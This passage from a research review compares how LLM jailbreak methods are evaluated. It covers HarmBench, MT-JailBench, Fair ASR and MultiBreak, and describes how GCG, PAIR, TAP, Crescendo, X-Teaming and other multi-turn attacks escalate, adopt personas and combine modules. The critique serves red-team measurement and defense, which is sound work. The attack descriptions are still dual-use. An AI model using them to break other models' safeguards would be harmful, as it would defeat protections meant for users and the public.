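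FlipAttack almost stopped working on better-defended models, succeeding on 0% of HarmBench behaviours with GPT-5.4 and 1.3% with GPT-6 Astra. Versions of SEMA-Auto trained against those models succeeded on 53.5% and 38.4%, but the two methods differ in training as well as in number of turns. Crescendo, which uses conversations but no training, succeeded on 9.4% and 3.8%. The experiment didn't include a single-message attacker trained against the same models, so it can't show how much of SEMA-Auto's lead depends on conversation.

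Some of SEMA-Auto's successes are also debatable. In one printed example, GPT-5.4 offers its account "in a non-operational, story-safe way", then tidies up the same outline when asked. All three judges count the final reply as a jailbreak. The success rate over ten attempts also depends heavily on the judge. On GPT-6 Astra, it was 74.2% with the HarmBench classifier and 56.0% with another judge.

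### Successes on different behaviours

A conversation search that is no more efficient than a single-message search could still be worth running if it found failures that the other missed. To show that it does, a researcher has to allow for chance. If a single-message search has a 50% chance of extracting the secret word from each of 100 chatbots, it will extract about 50 words. A second run of the same search would extract about 25 of the words that the first run missed. Extracting 25 of those words with a conversation search would therefore be no evidence that conversations reach different failures.

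In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) compared single-message and multi-turn attacks prompt by prompt. They encoded requests by replacing key words with harmless ones, then sent each request both whole in a single message and in pieces over several turns. Across eight models, single messages and conversations had similar success rates (21.0% and 24.1%) but often succeeded on different prompts. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single messages. For GPT-3.5, a third of successful attacks worked only as single messages and none worked only as conversations.

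The team ran each prompt only once in each format, so chance could explain part of the difference between them. The percentages for Claude 3 Opus fit only 12 successful attacks, of which five worked only as conversations and one only as a single message. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. With 24 successes in the same proportions, it would happen about 4% of the time.

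How well the models understood the attacks also affected the results. GPT-3.5 understood only 16.7% of the conversations and 25.0% of the single messages, so it may have resisted some attacks because it didn't understand them. Among attacks that each model understood, average success was 36.1% for conversations and 28.7% for single messages, a wider gap than among all attacks. The conversations followed a fixed plan that delivered a prompt in parts, so the experiment tests whether splitting a request changes the outcome, not whether an attacker can steer the conversation.

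Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn attacks covering 2,665 distinct harmful requests. The attacker's messages are fixed in advance, and the target writes its own replies. For comparison, ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreak prompts, wrote single-message attacks for the same requests. Conversations succeeded more often, and their lead grew with the number of turns. In one of the five request categories where single messages did worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by 44.8 percentage points.

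This supports the idea that some subjects look safe in single-message tests and unsafe in conversation, but the size of the gain is unreliable. The team built the benchmark from conversations that had succeeded against several models, and they describe no such selection for the single messages. They also chose the five categories because single messages had done badly in them, so some of the gap may be due to chance and would disappear if the test were repeated. Grouping attacks by category also doesn't show whether the single-message search would have found the missed failures with more attempts.

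Song and colleagues also found that retries alone can raise success by about as much as the 44.8 points in the category comparison. They sent the conversations from an older benchmark, RedQueen, to DeepSeek-R1-7B up to ten times each. Success rose from 18.5% on the first attempt to 62.8% within ten, a gain of 44.3 points. The target, attacks and requests all differ from those in the category comparison.

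The judges in this study also gave very different results. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, MultiBreak's success rate was 83.3% when judged by Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and 26.6% when judged by GPT-4o-mini. In a sample checked by people, Llama Guard's labels matched theirs much more often overall than GPT-4o-mini's did, but Llama Guard also labelled 60% of the harmless replies harmful.

The gain from conversation can also come from a single type of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get an AI agent to authorise payments it should have blocked. At the levels where the model had to resist persuasion, forged receipts succeeded in 1 of 2,184 single-turn cases and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn cases. The other six categories changed little. Across all the published counts, conversations had about a 14-fold advantage, which falls to about twofold without the forged receipts. Testing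 only single messages would have missed an important failure, but the results don't show a general weakness to long conversations.

Using different single-message attacks can also uncover new failures. Li, Han and colleagues tested six automated attacks on DERTA. The best one succeeded on 35.0% of behaviours, while the six together covered 68.3%. When a conversation search finds a failure that PAIR missed, a different single-message method might therefore have found it too. A convincing test would run several methods of both kinds, repeat each one, and count the behaviours that are elicited repeatedly in conversation but never with single messages.

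### A closer match to real misuse

Li, Han and colleagues argue that conversations are a more realistic test than single messages because people normally use chatbots over several turns. Their testers had only the access an ordinary chat window gives, so they couldn't edit the model's replies or see its output probabilities. The argument is reasonable as far as access goes, but it isn't evidence of what people who misuse chatbots do.

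In other ways, the study is less typical of misuse. Its testers were experienced professionals who had 30 minutes for each of many unrelated behaviours. A malicious user may have less skill but would probably care about only a few behaviours and could spend days on them. The success rate also depends on the interface. Cygnet's chat site ends the conversation when its circuit breaker is triggered, but its programming interface lets the user continue. Testers who continued past that point raised their success rate from 70.4% to 77.5%.

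Single-message attacks are also realistic, because someone can publish a working template and people with no skill at persuasion can paste it into a chat window. A conversation that depends on the target's replies is harder to share, although a program can automate it. In the agent setting that Nellessen and Kachman studied, the multi-turn attacker could use up to three turns but ended up using the same kind of short command as the single-turn attacker.

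Companies that run chatbots could use their records of misuse to test whether live conversations find failures that single messages miss. They could measure how often the first harmful reply came after several turns, then resend the final request without the earlier turns to see whether those were needed. If most requests still worked on their own, single-message tests would cover most of the danger, but if most failed, live conversations would deserve a much larger share of a red team's budget.

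## Comparing methods on equal terms: budgets, judges and interchangeable parts

Readers can't rank methods by their published success rates, because the rates come from different behaviours, targets, judges and budgets. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers and proposed a common one. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences on 510 behaviours, 110 of which involve an image.

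### What HarmBench settled and what it left open

Earlier papers differed in how much text the target could write before the judge read it. When the judge only looked for refusal phrases, this limit alone could change success rates by up to 30%. For example, if a program cuts off the heron chatbot after one polite sentence, the judge may miss a refusal in the second. Mazeika and colleagues let every target write 512 tokens and trained one classifier to judge most of the replies.

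No method won everywhere. These are success rates in per cent on HarmBench's 400 text behaviours:

| Target | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32.5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5 | 53.5 | 51.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5 | 58.8 | 66.5 |
| R2D2 | 5.5 | 48.0 | 60.8 |

The HarmBench team trained a model, R2D2, to refuse attack suffixes that GCG kept updating against it during training. GCG almost stopped working on R2D2, but TAP worked nearly as well on it as on Zephyr, a similar model without this training. A developer who tested R2D2 only with GCG would have thought it almost unbreakable.

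The averages at the bottom of the HarmBench results are also easy to misread. GCG averages 54.3% and TAP 45.2%, but GCG needs the target's weights, so it ran on only 19 of the models. On those 19, TAP averages 51.2%, which cuts GCG's lead from nine points to three.

HarmBench also supplies a second classifier for searches to use, so that no method can train on the judge that grades it. On a set of about 600 hand-labelled replies, the two classifiers made 51 and 41 mistakes, 26 of them on the same replies. If their mistakes were independent, they would have shared only three or four, so a search that fools one classifier will often fool the other. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless consider the classifiers distinct enough.

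HarmBench's 18 methods did not include GPTFuzzer or any multi-turn attack. Its newest targets included GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro. Later papers often reuse its behaviours and classifier, but their results are less comparable than they look, because a shared test set doesn't ensure that every method gets the same number of attempts.

### One reply against 392

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two attacks being compared on unequal numbers of attempts. An earlier paper reported success rates on Llama-2-13B of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation samples eight replies under each of 49 settings for the target's randomness, then submits the most harmful-looking of the 392 replies. GCG's figure came from a single reply to its final suffix.

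Even with a 1% chance of success per reply, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98%. A fairer test would also have let GCG try 392 of the 500 suffixes it passes through during its search. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that any attack with many attempts should have to beat simply repeating the unaltered request. When they sent each unaltered request to Llama-2-7B 50 times at a very high randomness setting, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

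### Units of cost

Researchers can count a budget in queries, turns, tokens, attacker calls or computation, and each unit favours different methods.

Suppose each turn with the heron chatbot adds 300 tokens, counting the message and the reply. Because each request repeats the whole conversation, the chatbot processes 300 tokens on the first turn, 600 on the second and 3,000 on the tenth. Over ten turns that adds up to 300 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 16,500 tokens, compared with 3,000 for ten separate messages. Caching removes most of this difference because it stores the work on earlier turns, leaving only 300 new tokens to process each turn.

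| Attack | Queries | Tokens without caching | New tokens with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate messages | 10 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| One live conversation of ten turns | 10 | 16,500 | 3,000 |
| One scripted conversation of ten turns | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The first two attacks count as equal under a limit of ten queries. If the limit is instead 16,500 tokens, with no caching, a tester could send 55 separate messages using the same number of tokens as the live conversation.

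The budget's unit also affects which attack is best. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) tests a long-context attack and measures its budget in tokens the target processes. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best context length was 1,000 tokens; with a budget of 50,000, it was 10,000. At the larger budget, about five long attempts therefore worked better than 50 short ones.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) calculates how many replies an attacker should ask for with each randomly altered request. If another reply costs as much as a new request, the attacker should ask for only one, because a new variation is always at least as useful. But with caching, the target reads each request only once. If reading a request costs as much as writing one reply, asking for about four replies to each request is cheapest.

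Counting only queries to the target leaves out calls to the attacker model. ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and places it in a new scenario, checks each rewrite before sending anything to the target. In tests reported in *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026), it could call the attacker model up to ten times for a single query to the target.

GCG is the hardest method to fit into a query budget, because it scores 512 suffixes per round without having the model write any replies. A budget of 100 queries doesn't cover one round if each suffix counts as a query. If only written replies count, all 500 rounds use none of the budget until the tester tries the final suffix.

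Computation is a fairer unit for GCG. The usual estimate for running a model once is

operations = 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens).

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare GCG, PAIR and a set of templates on one scale. Each round of its version of GCG tests 128 suffixes and computes one gradient, which the paper counts as three more runs. A round therefore takes 131 runs of the target, plus a reply and a verdict. A PAIR attempt takes one reply, one verdict and one call to the attacker model.

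This measure has gaps too. Nobody outside the company that runs a closed model knows exactly how much computation the model uses. And as Boreiko and colleagues point out, a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as using no computation, however much work went into finding them.

Budgets in money are easier to understand, though prices change. Chao and colleagues reported that PAIR cost about three cents and took about 34 seconds per successful jailbreak, while GCG took 1.8 hours on a specialised chip. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) divides total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That average can make a model look weak if the search finds one jailbreak and then many minor variations on it, so the project also estimates what it would cost an attacker to find just one.

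### Five conversational attacks under the same limits

*MT-JailBench*, published in May 2026, compares five multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours. Besides Crescendo, they are:

- **Chain of Attack (CoA)**, which writes several sequences of messages in advance and picks one. After each reply, it measures whether the conversation is getting closer to the harmful request, and repeats or goes back if not.
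- **Foot-in-the-Door (FITD)**, which plans a path of small steps from a harmless request to the real one. If the target refuses, it can insert a smaller step.
- **ActorBreaker**, which looks for "actors" connected with the behaviour and plans a conversation around each. For the heron chatbot, an actor might be a birdwatcher.
- **X-Teaming**, which writes a list of strategies, each with a persona, a setting and a plan for every turn. It rewrites weak messages with the help of written feedback, and starts again with another strategy if the first fails.

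The framework splits each attack into five modules. A judge scores the replies, a strategy sets the overall approach, and prompt generation writes the messages. Refinement rewrites a message that failed, and flow control determines whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

Every conversation had at most five turns. The generous budget allowed 50 exchanges with the target and kept each method's own way of restarting. The limited budget allowed ten exchanges, up to three retries per turn and no restarts. The team first let each method report success by its own judge, then counted only replies that all three judges in the study accepted. These are the results on GPT-4o, in per cent:

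| Attack | Generous, own judge | Limited, own judge | Generous, all three judges | Limited, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| CoA | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
| FITD | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |

CoA ranks first in the first column but third in the last. ActorBreaker's success rate falls by more than half when it can't try a second actor. FITD's success rate hardly depends on the budget, but most of its successes no longer count when the other judges have to agree.

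Even when judges must agree, an attack's own judge can still affect its results. FITD's lenient judge may have ended conversations that a stricter one would have continued, so FITD might do much better than 17.6% if its search used a better judge. The three judges also aren't fully independent, because all are GPT-4o with different instructions.

Even one shared judge can favour a method. If an attack truly succeeds on a share *α* of behaviours, and the judge accepts a share *h* of real successes and *f* of failures, the expected result is

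reported success = *hα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

Suppose two attacks both truly succeed half the time. A judge marks as successful 76% of the first attack's successes and 16% of its failures. For the second attack, it marks 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successful. The judge is right 80% of the time on both attacks, yet it reports a success rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each method and target.

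With the limited budget and all three judges, Crescendo led on three of the four targets. The *MT-JailBench* team conclude that it searches efficiently and that some newer methods owe their higher scores to larger budgets or more lenient judges. But X-Teaming led on all four targets when the judges were equally strict and the budget was generous:

| Target | Crescendo, generous | X-Teaming, generous | Crescendo, limited | X-Teaming, limited |
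|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5 | 19.0 | 37.7 | 18.3 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 64.8 | 79.3 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.8 | 59.5 | 45.9 | 39.0 |

Crescendo is therefore the better choice for a red team with ten exchanges per behaviour, and X-Teaming for one with 50, though this is uncertain for some targets. On GPT-4o, Crescendo's own-judge result was five points higher with the smaller budget, which is probably chance. Crescendo's lead over X-Teaming on Llama-3-70B is less than five points, so it could also be chance.

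Results also depend on the implementation. In *GRAF* (2025), Crescendo averaged 8.9% on HarmBench and an earlier version of ActorBreaker averaged 66.3%. Their order was reversed in *MT-JailBench*. *GRAF* had no official Crescendo code and used a third party's version.

### Swapping the parts

*MT-JailBench* uses its modules to test which part of an attack matters most. It starts with Crescendo on GPT-4o, with up to 20 exchanges, and replaces Crescendo's prompt generation with that of each other method in turn. It keeps the best version, then does the same for refinement and flow control.

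Prompt generation made the largest difference, and Crescendo's generator was the best. Changing the other two modules had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest methods, both write each message after reading the last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. This suggests adapting to replies helps, but the generators also differ in other ways.

The swaps also put some methods at a disadvantage. To make the parts fit together, the team cut CoA and FITD to one planned sequence each, and ActorBreaker to one actor. They tested each generator with Crescendo's other modules, so a generator that works well only with its own method's refinement would look weak.

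Another experiment tested whether an attack needs a list of strategies. The team gave Crescendo's and X-Teaming's generators the same refinement and flow control, then ran each up to 15 times. X-Teaming used a new strategy for each run, while Crescendo kept one and relied on randomness in the attacker model's writing to vary its attempts. Crescendo succeeded sooner, but the two ended at similar success rates.

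X-Teaming's opening messages were slightly more varied, but most of that difference disappeared over the rest of the conversation. A list of named strategies may therefore add less variety than it seems to. But the experiment measured success on behaviours, so it can't show whether the two generators exploited the same weaknesses.

The team then combined Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. The result, CrescendoX, beat both of its sources on 19 of 21 models. This selection includes the two exceptions, both from Anthropic:

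| Target | CrescendoX | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2 | 73.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 65.4 | 28.3 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5 | 38.7 | 25.2 | 32.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5 | 30.8 | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 0.6 |

The team chose the parts on GPT-4o, so success on many other models is good evidence that the combination is useful. However, the margin varies a lot between models and is only one behaviour on Gemini 3 Pro. These results also use only one of the three judges, the one that guides the search.

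Combining parts has also worked for single-message attacks. ReCode, by He and colleagues, combines one rewrite by an attacker model with random character changes and a code-style template. Within 20 queries, it succeeded on an average of 81% of behaviours across five models, compared with 57% for ReNeLLM and 39% for TAP. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) adds GCG to PAIR and reports that the success rate on Vicuna-7B rose from 44% to 78%. But GCG adds a lot of computation, and PAIR alone scored 75.8% on the same model with a different judge.

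*MT-JailBench* can't show whether conversations work better than single messages, because all its attacks are conversations. It also covers only text and relies on language models as judges, without human checks of the results.

### A common test for GCG, PAIR, TAP, GPTFuzzer and Crescendo

Running the five original methods side by side would show which was best under one set of conditions, but not why, since they differ in several ways at once. A better design would add intermediate versions, so that each comparison changes as little as possible:

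| Compare | With | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | The same suffix search, guided by a judge's score | Feedback signal |
| That suffix search | PAIR, guided by the same score | Search target |
| PAIR | GPTFuzzer, guided by the same score | Search target |
| PAIR | TAP | Branching and pruning |
| PAIR | The same attacker model in a live conversation, as in Crescendo | Delivery mode |

In the last comparison, the attacker model would see the same information in both versions, and only the target's access to its own earlier replies would change. The comparisons of search targets can't be controlled quite as tightly, because a program can swap tokens at random but needs a language model to rewrite a prompt.

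All versions would need to run on the same open model, since GCG requires access to the model's weights. The query budget should be shared across the whole test set, for example 20,000 queries for 200 behaviours, instead of fixed at 100 per behaviour. GPTFuzzer could then use many queries to find a good template and reuse it for many requests. For GCG, the researchers would limit computation and report the other methods' computation alongside it. They would also record tokens and attacker calls, and plot success at every budget instead of at a single one.

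A judge not used in the search would score the results, and people would check a sample from each method. The test would also need more behaviours than usual. With 200 behaviours and success rates near 50%, chance can easily produce a gap of ten percentage points between two equally good methods. About 800 behaviours would reduce that gap to five points.

*Fair ASR*, from August 2026, comes closest to comparing single-message attacks on equal terms. He and colleagues gave each of 11 methods up to 100 queries for each of 200 HarmBench behaviours, and used the same small attacker model for every method that needed one. The table shows averages over five targets for some of the methods. CodeAttack uses eight fixed templates, and Best-of-N makes random changes to a request.

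| Method | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| PAIR | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| TAP | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Best-of-N | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| CodeAttack | 90.7% | At most 8 |
| ReNeLLM | 98.7% | 3.9 |

The ranking of methods depends on the query budget, the target model and the judge. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a higher success rate than Best-of-N after five queries (60.5% against 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% against 96.0%). In a second test with GPT-5 as the target, 20 queries and a stricter judge, TAP succeeded on 50% of behaviours, CodeAttack on 33% and Best-of-N on 7%.

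The settings also hurt some methods. He and colleagues ran PAIR as one stream of up to 100 attempts, instead of the many short streams its designers recommend. GPTFuzzer had to search separately for each request, so it got no credit for finding templates that work on many requests. The study leaves out multi-turn attacks and GCG.

*Risk Under Pressure* compares GCG with PAIR and the templates. On the 8B Tulu 3 model, after its final stage of training, GCG needed about seven times as much computation as PAIR to succeed on half the behaviours. But Ehghaghi and colleagues stopped GCG after ten rounds, when it had tested at most 1,280 suffixes instead of the original 256,000. The paper's absolute computation figures are about a quarter of what its formula and stated text lengths imply, so the ratios are more reliable.

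One of their results shows why a common test needs several methods. They compared Qwen3-4B with a version that its developers had trained further for safety. The extra training lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%.

A result missing from one study can't be taken from another, even when both test the same target model, because the test conditions can differ. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 85.0% of behaviours in *Fair ASR*, with up to 100 queries, a 7B attacker model and one judge. Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% in the strictest *MT-JailBench* test, with ten queries, a 32B attacker model and three judges that all had to agree.
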